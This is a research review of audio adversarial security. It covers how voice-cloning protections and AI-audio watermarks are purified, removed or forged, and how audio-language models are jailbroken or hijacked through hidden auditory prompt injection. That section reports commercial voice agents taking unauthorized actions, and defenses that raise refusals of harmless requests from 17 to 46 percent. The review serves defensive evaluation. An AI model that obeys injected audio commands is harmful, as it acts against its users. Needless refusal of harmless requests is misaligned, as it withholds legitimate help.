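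That argument requires too much of the attacker, who doesn't need the exact original, only speech close enough to the real voice for the cloning system to copy. A generative model trained on pairs of clean and ClearMask-processed speech could learn to fill in 12 missing bands from the surrounding sound, much as Fan and colleagues' second stage learned to repair the damage from the first. It might not succeed, since the texture change affects the whole recording, and the published tests don't show whether it would.

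Wang and colleagues also considered using adversarial training to make the cloning system robust. They estimated that this would take more than 20 days, 150 times as long as ordinary training, and called it potentially impractical. But 20 days is not much of an obstacle for someone who can keep a recording for years. They also assumed that the training examples would be generated with 1,000 steps of PGD, but an attacker could generate them with ClearMask in about a minute per clip.

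#### SceneGuard and audible noise

SceneGuard gives up on hiding the noise. The protected recording is

x′(t) = x(t) + γ · m(t) · n(t)

where *n* is the background sound, γ sets its overall loudness, and *m* is a mask between 0 and 1 that turns it up or down over time. The method chooses γ and *m* to make the speaker's embedding less similar to the original, while keeping the speech 10 to 20 dB louder than the background.

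The noise has a small effect even before an attacker tries to remove it. It lowered the similarity between the embeddings of the protected and original clips from 1.000 to 0.945, while plain Gaussian noise lowered it to 0.968. Sang and Liu present the protective noise as a defense against training a cloning model, but they measured embedding similarity instead of training one. In the test that did involve cloning, the attacker's success rate fell from 20.0 to 13.3 percent. The cloning system in that test was weak, failing on 80 percent of unprotected recordings.

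Sang and Liu also reported that denoising, low-pass filtering and down-sampling strengthened the protection, since they lowered the similarity further. But a low-pass filter removes part of the speaker's voice from any recording, protected or not. Without the same measurement on filtered, unprotected speech, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from SceneGuard. An attacker who noticed that a filter made the clone worse would also leave it out.

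Modern denoisers are the obvious way to attack protective background noise, because they are built to separate speech from sounds like traffic and crowds. Sang and Liu tested SceneGuard against spectral subtraction, an older method that assumes steady noise. They cite the DEMUCS result against SafeSpeech as evidence that imperceptible noise is fragile, but do not report running DEMUCS on SceneGuard. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might separate the speech from the background.

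### Independent measurements in 2026

Earlier tests of these methods used different cloning systems and different measures, so their results are hard to compare. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open cloning systems through the same tests, including tests on recordings protected with SafeSpeech and two other methods, Enkidu and POP. They found that protective noise substantially reduces cloning performance. They also cleaned the protected recordings with DEMUCS and cloned them again, but they did not tune DEMUCS to any of the protections, so a protection that still works after this cleaning has passed only an easy test.

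The benchmark also includes plain Gaussian noise, a baseline missing from most of the protection papers. If random noise of the same loudness prevents cloning just as well, optimizing the noise has achieved nothing. In this benchmark, however, the random noise may be louder than the protective noise. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.03137 of full scale, or about 1,028 units in 16-bit audio, and Sang and Liu give almost the same number as the typical maximum change for protective noise. Noise that never exceeds a limit can't have more power than Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals that limit, and usually has less.

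The limit on the protective noise is about 16 times the 66 units that Chen and colleagues allowed in most of their attacks on speaker recognition, so purifiers designed for fainter perturbations have removed much of this louder noise.

*TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) tested AntiFake and SafeSpeech against the two-stage purifier from De-AntiFake. The purifier cut AntiFake's success rate from 0.97 to 0.41 and SafeSpeech's from 0.95 to 0.49. The paper reports no tuning of the purifier to either protection. This supports the 2025 result with a newer set of cloning systems and is some of the first evidence that the purifier also works on SafeSpeech.

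Yue and colleagues count a defense as successful when the cloned voice is closer to a chosen decoy speaker than to the real one, and they treat 0.5 as chance. The 0.41 after purification therefore means that 59 percent of the clones were closer to the real speaker. Some of those clones might still fail a bank's voice check, since the score doesn't measure how many a verifier rejected. The measure also suits AntiFake, which pulls the voice towards another speaker, better than SafeSpeech, which tries to spoil the synthetic speech. Similar drops are reported with a second purifier, SafeEar, but the paper that introduced SafeEar describes a deepfake detector, and it is unclear how Yue and colleagues used it to clean audio.

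Their own method uses similar noise for a different purpose. The owner of a text-to-speech model makes a perturbed clip that causes the model and its copies to produce the decoy's voice. If the owner suspects that a company is selling a stolen copy, they can submit the clip to the company's service and check whether it returns the decoy's voice. This still worked 83 percent of the time after purification. Yue and colleagues call the purifier an adaptive attack, but nobody had trained it on their clips either. Unlike someone posting a protected recording, the owner can keep the clip secret until they need it and replace it if it stops working.

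## Watermarks for AI-generated audio

An audio watermark is a faint signal added to a recording so that software can detect it later. A company that sells synthetic voices could mark every clip it generates, and a social media platform could check uploads for the mark. A watermark only has to stay readable, whereas protective noise is meant to stop people from copying a voice. But watermarks have the same second-mover problem as protective noise, because nobody can strengthen the mark in a clip that is already public.

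Developers usually train two networks together: an encoder that adds the mark and a detector that looks for it. Some marks only show that a clip is synthetic. Others carry a message, often of 16 or 32 bits, that identifies the model or customer. A message decoder produces bits for any clip, marked or not, so the system accepts a clip only if enough of the bits match the expected message. If an unmarked clip gives random bits, the chance that at least *m* of *n* bits match is

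P = Σₖ₌ₘⁿ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

If a detector requires at least 13 of 16 bits to match, random bits will pass with probability 697/65,536, or about 1 percent. With a threshold of 10, the probability is 23 percent. A watermark is therefore nearly useless if only 60 percent of its bits are correct after an attack, and it is gone at 50 percent, which is the average match rate for random bits.

A watermark may survive ordinary processing, such as compression by a messaging app, and still fail when someone deliberately tries to remove it. Resistance to forgery, in which someone adds the watermark to a genuine recording to make it appear synthetic, is a separate property.

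### AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) presented AudioSeal in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. AudioSeal's encoder outputs a quiet waveform to add to the speech, and its detector gives the probability that each sample is watermarked, so it can find one synthetic sentence in a longer recording. During training, they altered the marked clips with filters, noise, echo and compression. MP3 compression isn't differentiable, so they passed the gradient straight through it, the same approximation that attackers use in BPDA.

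AudioSeal's reported average AUC was 0.97 over unedited audio and 14 kinds of edit, compared with 0.84 for WavMark. Its worst result was 0.61, after a high-pass filter. The AUC is calculated separately for each edit, so these scores don't show how well one fixed threshold works across all of them. A platform has to choose its threshold without knowing how a clip has been edited.

WavMark uses an invertible network to hide a 32-bit message in the audio's frequency content (*Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, 2024). It repeats the message every second, along with a fixed pattern that marks where the detector should start reading. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of audio watermarks, lists compression, quantization and echo among the edits WavMark was trained to withstand. In San Roman and colleagues' test, detection was almost perfect after MP3 compression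 but fell to chance after low-pass filtering, white noise or the neural codec EnCodec.

*Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (2023) proposes Timbre, a watermark that speakers add to their own recordings. If someone trains a cloning model on those recordings, the cloned speech should carry the mark too, which the paper argues earlier watermarks can't achieve. A clone's sentences have different words and timing from the original recordings, so Timbre repeats its message throughout the clip. Its training includes converting audio to a Mel spectrogram and back with Griffin-Lim, steps that many cloning systems also use.

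### Surviving ordinary processing

*AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the three schemes with 12 common edits on 20,000 clips from each of two datasets. It measured quality with ViSQOL, which scores a clip against its original from 1 to 5, and treated 3 or more as good. The marks largely survived time stretching, filtering and echo at that quality. The neural codecs EnCodec and SoundStream and the ordinary codec Opus often removed them.

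San Roman and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.00 for AudioSeal after EnCodec compression. Liu and colleagues' results may differ partly because they set the detection threshold on unedited audio and kept it fixed. They also tested a range of compression levels. The watermarks were less reliable on women's voices than on men's after some edits, including added noise.

Wen and colleagues surveyed 22 watermarking schemes and reproduced nine. They tested 22 types of attack in 109 configurations on more than 200,000 marked clips of speech and singing. Their attacker knew nothing about the watermark, so many of the tests also show what happens to marks during ordinary handling. The schemes' designers had mostly made claims about digital edits. None had shown that a mark survives being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, and only Timbre's designers had tested voice cloning to any extent.

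The table shows whether each of the three marks survived. "Mild only" means a mark survived edits that kept ViSQOL at 4 or more, but not stronger edits that kept it at 3 or more.

| Test | WavMark | AudioSeal | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | Mild only | Yes | Mild only |
| MP3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low-pass filter | Mild only | Yes | Yes |
| Time stretch | Mild only | No | Yes |
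| Cutting out sections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pitch shift | No | No | No |
| Re-recording at 0.5 m | Yes | No | Yes |
| Re-recording at 5 m | No | No | No |
| Voice conversion | No | No | No |
| Speech from a model trained on marked clips | No | Not tested | Yes |

Pitch shifting defeated all nine schemes, leaving fewer than 60 percent of the bits correct while the ViSQOL audio quality score stayed above 4. Timbre did best overall. Its central claim held up when Wen and colleagues trained text-to-speech models on Timbre-marked recordings, because nearly all the message bits survived in the new speech. But the mark disappeared when they gave a ready-made cloning model a marked clip as a reference.

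Some of these failures are uncertain. Wen and colleagues mainly measured how many message bits survived, but AudioSeal detects its mark separately from the message. It might still flag a clip as synthetic when the message is unreadable, which could help explain why AudioSeal failed their time-stretch test but not the one in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The re-recording test used only five clips per scheme.

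### Deliberate removal

San Roman and colleagues tested attacks on AudioSeal, their own watermark. With access to the detector, they increased its error by around 80 percent while keeping the PESQ quality score above 4. Attackers without access had to train a substitute detector, and their attacks degraded the audio much more. San Roman and colleagues concluded that the detector's weights must stay secret. The released version's weights are public, so a company that wanted this protection would have to train its own version and keep the weights private.

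Liu and colleagues used the public models to show how much an attacker's access matters. With full access, they removed every mark from all three schemes at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, with average ViSQOL scores of 3.2 and 3.9 on the two datasets. With access only to the detector's outputs, they could still remove WavMark and Timbre marks at ViSQOL scores of about 4 or more, given enough queries. AudioSeal's presence detector was harder to evade, and removing its mark pushed the score below 3. Limiting queries would help defend against attacks that rely on the detector's outputs.

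#### Hiding the signs of tampering

A defender might also look for signs that someone has tampered with the mark. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evade*, found that Liu and colleagues' attacks leave the decoder's bit probabilities in unusual places. They built a detector that measures how far each probability *pᵢ* lies from its usual mean *μ*, in standard deviations *σ*:

zᵢ = (pᵢ − μ) / σ

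The test flags a clip if the value for any bit is more extreme than 99.7 percent of normal values. With 16 independent bits, it should wrongly flag about 5 percent of untouched clips (1 − 0.997¹⁶). The measured rates were 3 to 9 percent.

Ding and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack that keeps the probabilities in the normal range. The table shows the share of attacked clips that the tampering detector caught, as a range across three datasets. "Replacement" changes one message into another, and "creation" adds a mark to unmarked audio. The last two columns show results for a version of the attack that also optimizes audio quality.

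| Attack | Scheme | Earlier attack caught | Adaptive attack caught | ViSQOL after adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | AudioSeal | 93–100% | 0% | 4.69 |
| Removal | Timbre | 100% | 0% | 4.61 |
| Replacement | AudioSeal | 98–100% | 5–18% | 4.70 |
| Replacement | Timbre | 100% | 2–8% | 4.56 |
| Creation | AudioSeal | 100% | 2–13% | 4.65 |
| Creation | Timbre | 100% | 0% | 4.83 |

Watermarked clips had quality scores of 4.92 for AudioSeal and 4.66 for Timbre before any attack, so the adaptive attack reduced quality only slightly. Ding and colleagues summarize the detection rates for replacement and creation as below 10 percent, but two of the ranges for AudioSeal extend above that.

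The detector flagged none of the clips from the removal attack, which is below its false-alarm rates, so the attacked clips looked more typical than real ones. A defender could exploit this by flagging clips whose probabilities are all unusually close to the mean. The first version of the attack aims to keep all 16 probabilities within one standard deviation of the mean. If the probabilities were independent and normally distributed, only about 0.2 percent of untouched clips would meet that condition. The quality-optimized version allows two standard deviations, which about 47 percent of untouched clips would meet under the same assumptions, so it would be much harder to detect this way.

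The attack needs gradients from the decoder, but not the hidden message or the watermark's training data. Keeping the decoder private would block this form of the attack.

#### Removal without access to the detector

Secrecy offers less protection against attacks that never use the detector. The voice conversion models in Wen and colleagues' study reduced bit recovery to about 50 percent for every scheme tested, without access to the detector. Wen and colleagues said that such models largely preserve quality, but by a loose standard of roughly half the original score. The best model, RVC, scored 4.04 on ViSQOL, while another scored 2.54.

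*SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) went further with an attack that uses neither queries nor examples from the target watermark. Marks that survive cloning tend to leave steady patterns in the audio, and the attack learns from public speech to separate such patterns from the voice. The table gives results for 100 clips per scheme in each of two datasets, with quality scores for the second, WSJ0. UTMOS predicts listeners' ratings from 1 to 5 from the clip alone, while PESQ compares the clip with the clean recording.

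| Scheme | Removed, Flickr | Removed, WSJ0 | UTMOS, before and after | PESQ, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 84% | 85% | 4.17, 4.25 | 4.11, 3.35 |
| WavMark | 91% | 99% | 4.10, 4.18 | 3.70, 2.91 |
| Timbre | 94% | 100% | 4.03, 4.10 | 3.66, 2.94 |
| AudioMarkNet | 100% | 100% | 4.01, 4.22 | 2.97, 3.57 |

AudioMarkNet, from 2025, is another watermark meant to survive cloning. Ding, Ma and colleagues also tried existing tools for cleaning up speech. The noise-removal program NoiseReduce removed an average of 94 percent of the marks in the Flickr dataset and 64 percent in WSJ0, but it considerably damaged the audio quality. Three speech enhancement networks nearly always removed fewer than 20 percent of the marks from schemes other than AudioMarkNet.

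The attack's measured effect on audio quality depends on the metric. The attacked clips have slightly higher UTMOS scores than the watermarked ones, perhaps because the attack also cleans up the recording, but PESQ scores fell clearly for three of the four sets. San Roman and colleagues regarded a PESQ below 4 as serious damage, though three of the schemes score below 4 here even before the attack. The word error rate was about 3 percentage points higher on attacked Timbre clips than on clean speech, so the words mostly remained clear. A listening test would show how much people notice the change in quality.

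SweepMark also removed Timbre's main advantage, which is that its mark carries over into speech from models trained on marked recordings. Ding and colleagues trained three text-to-speech systems on attacked recordings and found no Timbre mark in any of the new speech. Without the attack, at least 98 percent of the new speech carried the mark.

These results may still understate what a well-informed attacker can do. *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks apply the same distortions to every scheme, and proposes choosing a different attack for each scheme after studying a few pairs of clean and watermarked clips.

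### Resisting forgery

Testing only ordinary edits makes forgery look harder than it is, because such edits almost never produce a valid mark by chance. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, false detections stayed close to zero under every edit except coarse quantization. Attackers who could query the detector forged marks only by badly damaging the audio, but those with full access forged marks in all the schemes while preserving quality.

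The creation attacks in *Learning to Evade* confirm this for attackers with access to the decoder's gradients. Most of the forged messages still decoded correctly close to 100 percent of the time after filtering, added noise or MP3 compression. Liu and colleagues' forged marks were quieter but less durable.

Someone who wants to make genuine speech look AI-generated may not need to attack the watermark. AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre can all add a mark to any finished recording, so anyone with the encoder can mark real speech. A politician's supporters could do this to make a damaging recording look synthetic. Keeping the detector secret doesn't prevent this, so the watermark's owner would also have to restrict access to the encoder, or at least control which recordings people can submit to it.

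### What a removable mark is still good for

The designers' best reply is that a watermark that survives ordinary handling is useful even if an expert can remove it. Many people who share synthetic speech have no reason to hide its origin, and others won't make the effort. San Roman and colleagues present AudioSeal as ready for use in voice synthesis services, and its results on compression and noise support that use. A platform could use such a watermark to label many clips automatically and trace some of them to a particular model.

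Still, a missing watermark doesn't show that a clip is genuine, since its maker may have removed the mark or used a generator that never added one. False alarms also matter when a platform checks many clips. In San Roman and colleagues' example, a platform checks a billion clips a day, and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent leaves about a million for people to review. Liu and colleagues' benchmark allows a false-positive rate of up to 1 percent, which could leave up to ten times as many.

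#### Marks built into the generator

Some newer methods put the mark into the generation process instead of adding it afterwards. *P2Mark* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this for open-source models, whose users can skip a separate watermarking step by changing a few lines of code. It merges the mark into the weights of the component that produces the final waveform. The mark withstood processing about as well as existing marks, so its advantage is being harder to skip. Ren and colleagues say that users can't remove it from the released model, but someone might replace the marked component with an unmarked one that accepts the same input.

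Evidence that watermarks can survive better comes mainly from music. In *MusicMark*, Yun, Yun and colleagues (2026) embed the message earlier, while a diffusion model is forming a song's internal representation. They argue that neural codecs discard faint additions but preserve musical content, so a mark within that content should last longer. They report that their mark survived both neural codecs and conversion to another singer's voice substantially better than added marks did. However, they trained their detector on EnCodec and singer conversion, which gave it an advantage in similar tests.

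*MARC* (2026) describes a mark for models that generate audio one token at a time, and reports that its message survived the codecs tested and attempts to overwrite it with a second mark. SweepMark's four targets all add marks to finished recordings, so its success rates don't apply to marks added during generation. Codecs and singer conversion are fixed transformations, and an attack optimized against the detector would be a much harder test.

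## Defenses for audio-language models

Audio-language models take speech as input and answer in text or speech. A successful attack on one can change what the model does, whereas an attack on an ASR model produces a wrong transcript. This difference matters more when the audio-language model can send email or edit a calendar.

Early voice assistants used ASR to transcribe the request and a separate text model to answer the transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer models process the audio directly. In many of them, an encoder turns the sound into features, and an adapter converts these into vectors like those the language model uses for words. Others convert the audio into discrete tokens. Neither design produces an intermediate transcript that a text filter could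 check.

The attacker may be the user, who wants an answer that safety training should prevent (a jailbreak), or a third party who hides a signal in a recording that the user later asks the model to process. Chen and colleagues tested the second kind of attack on 13 models. It produced the attacker's chosen behavior 79 to 96 percent of the time on average, even though the attacker didn't know what the user would ask. It also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft take actions the user hadn't authorized. The attacker needs the model's parameters, but many companies publish these or release a closely related model.

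Safety training done on text may not carry over to sound. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) asked two open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, harmful questions. Neither these models nor the text models they are built on complied when the questions were ordinary speech. When an optimized perturbation was added to the speech, the two audio models complied 79 and 92 percent of the time. An attacker may not need gradients. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, across ten open models, plain spoken requests succeeded 7 percent of the time and an attack that varies how the request sounds succeeded 46 percent of the time.

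These rates depend heavily on how answers are judged. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaMA-Omni complied with 41 percent of harmful requests in ordinary speech, while Djanibekov and colleagues had found that it complied with none. Chen and Kim's group used a language model as judge, whereas Djanibekov's group counted affirmative replies. Their questions and voices also differed, so success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable.

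### Adversarial noise in the real world

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) optimized background noises that make Qwen2-Audio output a wake phrase or a command. The noises worked every time as digital files. When the researchers played them on a laptop and recorded them with a phone, noises optimized without allowance for playback never worked. Applying EOT to room distortions, by shifting the noise in time and masking random frequencies during optimization, raised the success rate to 70 percent, and adding random noise as well raised it to 100 percent. Instructing the model to ignore background noise made no difference to the wake-phrase attack.

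They then altered the audio in three ways that the optimization had not included. The table shows how often the wake phrase still appeared.

| Alteration | Setting | Digital file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample rate | 0.8 or 1.2 times the original | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate | 0.4, 0.6 or 1.4 times the original | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction | Full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise reduction | 25 to 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
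| EnCodec | 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec | 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

The percentages appear to come from running the model repeatedly on a single noise clip, so they measure how reliably that clip worked, not what share of attacks would survive.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected an informed attacker to get around these alterations, but their only direct evidence is for time shifts. Shifting the noise stopped it from working unless it had been optimized with shifts. They ran no adaptive attack on EnCodec, the most effective of the three. EnCodec's quantizer blocks ordinary gradients, but Prescott and colleagues got useful gradients past it when attacking speech recognizers. The attack on 13 models also had to get past a similar step, the conversion of audio into tokens. Neither result shows that an attacker could force an exact phrase through EnCodec, but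 both make it unlikely that the quantizer alone would prevent it.

### Three defenses against jailbreaks

*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi et al., 2024) adds random noise to the incoming audio. SPIRIT (Djanibekov et al.) replaces some of the model's internal activations. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao et al., 2025) adds a fixed pattern to every input, which is meant to make the model refuse jailbreak requests. The table gives the attack success rates each team reported on one model.

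| Defense | Model | No defense | Attack that ignores the defense | Adaptive attack | Later test by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGuard | S-FlanT5 | 90.9% | 2.5% | 68.2% | Similar noise on other models |
| SPIRIT | Qwen2-Audio | 79.5% | 1.0% | Not run | None known |
| ALMGuard | LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% | 2.9% | About 66–69% | Only its choice of frequencies |

#### SpeechGuard

SpeechGuard borrows noise flooding from Rajaratnam and Kalita's detector, but uses the noise to drown out the perturbation instead of to detect it. The defense stopped about a third of adaptive attack attempts. The speech was 60 dB stronger than the perturbation without the defense but only 10 dB stronger with it, a roughly 300-fold increase in the perturbation's amplitude. Peri and colleagues concluded that the defense provides some robustness.

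However, the attack wasn't designed to find the quietest perturbation, since it had no noise limit and stopped at the first harmful answer. Its steps were also ten times larger than the ordinary attack's, which alone makes the perturbation 20 dB louder for the same number of steps. It ran for at most 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues acknowledged that a longer attack could succeed more often. They also don't describe averaging over draws of the defense's noise. But the results may overstate the attack's success, because a clip that succeeded under one draw might fail under the next.

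The noise also makes the model less useful. On the paper's most helpful speech model, noise at 30 dB below the speech cut the share of helpful answers from 81 to 69 percent. The adaptive test used louder noise, at 24 dB below the speech, and the paper gives no helpfulness figure for that level.

Two later groups tested the same idea on other models. Djanibekov and colleagues found that white noise stopped 96 to 99 percent of attacks not designed to overcome it, but raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on clean audiobook speech from 2.6 percent to between 7 and 28 percent. Jin and colleagues tested Gaussian noise on LLaMA-Omni against an adaptive version of AdvWave, a jailbreak attack designed for audio-language models, and the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. Peri and colleagues did not release their models, so their results are difficult to reproduce exactly.

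#### SPIRIT

SPIRIT looks for the neurons that an attack disturbs most. For neuron *i* and a sequence of *L* positions, it computes

ΔAᵢ = (1/L) · Σₙ |Aᵢ(xₙ + δₙ) − Aᵢ(xₙ)|

where *Aᵢ* is the neuron's activation. If a neuron outputs 0.2 and 0.5 on a clean clip and 0.9 and 0.1 on the attacked one, its average change is (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55. SPIRIT ranks the neurons by this score and overwrites the activations of the top few percent with their values from clean audio.

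A deployed system has no clean copy of an attacked clip, so it would have to use a denoised one. Djanibekov and colleagues used denoised copies to measure the quality of ordinary answers, but they used the real clean recordings to measure safety. The model already refused the harmful questions in clean speech, so copying clean activations into it should largely restore the refusals. The success rate of 1 percent therefore doesn't show how well the defense would work in use.

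The denoiser alone stopped 99.2 percent of the same attacks, which suggests that the attacks were fragile. SPIRIT's measured advantage is in answer quality. Patching the language model kept it at 6.8 on a ten-point scale, the same as without a defense, while the denoiser alone lowered it to 6.3.

The safety score can also count gibberish as safe, because it searches answers for set phrases. One variant, which adds a constant to activations in the audio encoder, scored 100 percent but raised the WER on clean speech to 86 percent.

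Djanibekov and colleagues argued that they had already assumed a highly capable attacker who can compute gradients through the model. Their attack was white-box but not adaptive, because they computed the gradients on the undefended model. An adaptive attacker would include the denoiser and the patching in the optimization. In the real-world noise study, a digital clip made without knowledge of noise reduction still worked in 70 percent of runs at full strength.

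#### ALMGuard

ALMGuard uses an adversarial perturbation for defense. It optimizes one pattern *δ* to make the model refuse many different jailbreaks:

minimize over δ: average of ℓ(M(x) + m ⊙ δ, refusal), subject to |m ⊙ δ| ≤ ε

Here *M(x)* is the Mel spectrogram of a jailbreak clip, *m* is a mask that restricts the pattern to certain frequency bands, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. To choose the bands, Jin and colleagues divided each band's effect on refusals by its effect on transcription. A band with gradients of 0.6 for refusal and 0.2 for transcription gets a score of 3, while a band with 0.8 for both gets a score of 1. For most models, they kept the 48 highest-scoring bands out of 128. They trained the pattern on 50 recordings and three kinds of attack.

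Across four models, the pattern cut AdvWave's average success rate from 53.5 to 4.6 percent. It also worked against another acoustic attack not used in its training. It did little against jailbreaks that rely on persuasive wording, whose success rate fell from 41 to 36 percent.

For the adaptive test, Jin and colleagues added the defensive pattern to the input at every step of AdvWave's optimization. They reported that ALMGuard reduced the attack's success rate by 11.9 percent from that of the original attack. The resulting rate is 66 percent if they meant percentage points and 69 percent if they meant a relative reduction. They described the defense as strongly robust to adaptive attacks because the success rate was above 70 percent against all five alternative defenses. But an attacker who knew the pattern still succeeded about two-thirds of the time, more than 20 times as often as one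 who ignored it.

The adaptive attacker had the exact pattern, so keeping it secret might help. But the method's code is public, and an attacker with the same model could train a similar pattern and optimize against that. Jin and colleagues did not report whether such an attack would work against the real pattern. They also ran the adaptive test on only one model with one attack.

The October 2026 study by Chen, Kim and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent check of ALMGuard. When they removed parts of an attacker's perturbation at the frequencies ALMGuard selects, the attack's success rate was 15 percent. When they removed parts at random frequencies, it averaged 17 percent, with a range of 15 to 19. Chen and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive and note that it doesn't test ALMGuard's original purpose, but it raises the question of whether the selected bands are better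 than random ones. Jin and colleagues showed that masking lowered the word error rate on ordinary speech from 27 percent to 9 percent. But a random mask of the same size might have protected transcription equally well, simply by altering fewer bands.

### Newer defenses and missing re-tests

More recent defenses also act inside the model. *AEGIS* (2026) reads a risk score from the model's middle layers and, when the score is high, switches on small trained adapters in later layers to strengthen refusal. The evaluation covered six models and three sets of audio jailbreaks. *SARSteer*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces a way to adjust activations to encourage refusals, because steering methods made for text models failed on audio input.

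No well-known study has re-tested SPIRIT, AEGIS or SARSteer, and nobody outside the ALMGuard team appears to have attacked the complete ALMGuard defense. The lack of a published break is not evidence that these defenses are robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) bypassed twelve defenses for text models with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

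Some defenses make no claim about adversarial audio. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) presents a form of safety training for plain harmful questions in speech and warns that attacks on the audio may still be a risk. Testing a defense only on harmful text read aloud can't show whether it resists such attacks. *AudioGuard* (2026) makes the same point about safety filters, since such a test covers little beyond what a transcript filter could catch.

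A defense can also lower attack success by making a model refuse too much. In the comparison of ten open models, the models refused 17 percent of harmless requests without a defense, 31 percent with a system called VoiceShield Guard, and 46 percent with a defensive prompt.

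## Why the claims fail: causes the cases share

The table takes one defense from each of the eight cases.

| Defense | Claim | Designers' own test | Stronger test | Result | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency, 2019 | Withstands adaptive attacks if it splits clips at random | Three adaptive attacks | Tramèr and colleagues rebuilt one of them | Every clip evaded it, with 1 dB more noise | Detection of ordinary targeted attacks |
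| WaveGuard, 2021 | Processing the audio exposes attacks | Ordinary attacks: AUC mostly 0.99 or more | Designers' adaptive attack | Three of five transformations failed at −33 dB or quieter, the other two only with loud noise | The Mel version, which no well-known attack has beaten quietly |
| FeCo with adversarial training, 2022 | The most robust combination tested | PGD with 50 random draws per step: 85.5% accuracy | Same team, with 275 draws and smaller steps | 60.6% accuracy | A 13.6-point lead over adversarial training alone |
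| AudioPure, 2023 | More robust than adversarial training | PGD with adjoint gradients: 84% accuracy | End-to-end attack on speaker verification by Bai and colleagues | Equal error rate rose from 3.85% to 10.4% | The spoken-digit result, still untested with direct gradients |
| PVP, 2026 | Changing precision exposes attacks | Ordinary attacks: AUC 0.86–0.94 | Designers' attack on all three precisions | AUC 0.47–0.48 | A hybrid with DistriBlock, which took 14–19 dB more noise to beat than PVP alone |
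| AntiFake, 2023 | Stops systems from cloning a voice | Leading cloning systems, with high protection rates | Two-stage purifier by Fan and colleagues | Accepted clones rose from 15% to 66% | Protection against people who don't clean the audio |
| AudioSeal, 2024 | The mark survives editing and is hard to remove without the detector | 14 kinds of edit, plus removal attacks | SweepMark, without access to the detector | 84–85% of marks removed | Labeling of clips that nobody tries to clean |
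| ALMGuard, 2025 | Resists adaptive jailbreaks | Ordinary attack: 2.9% success | Designers' adaptive attack | 66–69% success | Lower attack success than with five other defenses |

The WaveGuard, FeCo, PVP and ALMGuard teams tested their own defenses against adaptive attacks. The FeCo team lowered its main figure as a result. The PVP and ALMGuard papers still describe their methods as resistant to adaptive attacks, although such attacks beat PVP every time and ALMGuard about two-thirds of the time.

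### Thirteen defenses that had already faced attacks

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether better testing had produced better defenses. By their count, almost no new defenses were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They selected thirteen defenses from the three main machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Twelve were for images, and the other was the temporal dependency detector for speech.

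The researchers chose the thirteen defenses before attacking them and reported on every one, so they did not hide any failed attacks. But they picked each one to illustrate a different idea, so the sample isn't random and can't be used to estimate how often defenses fail. "Circumvented" means that accuracy fell well below the published figure, not always to zero. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

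The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Designers had often borrowed an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own defense. Seven of the new attacks worked partly because they optimized through the whole defense, five because they used a better loss, and five because they searched more effectively. The attack on the speech detector did all three.

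### Tests that ignore the defense

Das and colleagues' compression tool and SPIRIT were not tested against adaptive attacks, and researchers have mostly tested protective noise and watermarks against ordinary editing. Such tests don't even measure the fragility of existing attacks consistently. When Prescott and colleagues ran the same kind of non-adaptive attack on two speech recognizers, MP3 compression cut Whisper's word error rate from 38 to 20 percent but raised wav2vec 2.0's from 10 to 17.5 percent. The attack had done less damage to wav2vec 2.0, so compression added more errors than it removed.

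### The wrong loss or too few steps

An attacker who knows about the defense can still optimize the wrong loss function. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if optimizing it perfectly could still fail to produce a working attack. The adaptive attack on FraudWhistler had this problem because its loss left out the differences between scores that the detector examines. An inconsistent loss can still produce a working attack, as the one used to break EMPIR did.

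Stopping an attack early can be just as misleading. One of the thirteen defenses trained several image networks to disagree about wrong answers, so that a single perturbation would be less likely to fool them all. Its reported accuracy under attack was 48 percent. The table shows how that figure changed as Tramèr and colleagues improved the search for perturbations.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
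|---|---|
| Published attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second algorithm on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of the second algorithm | 0% |

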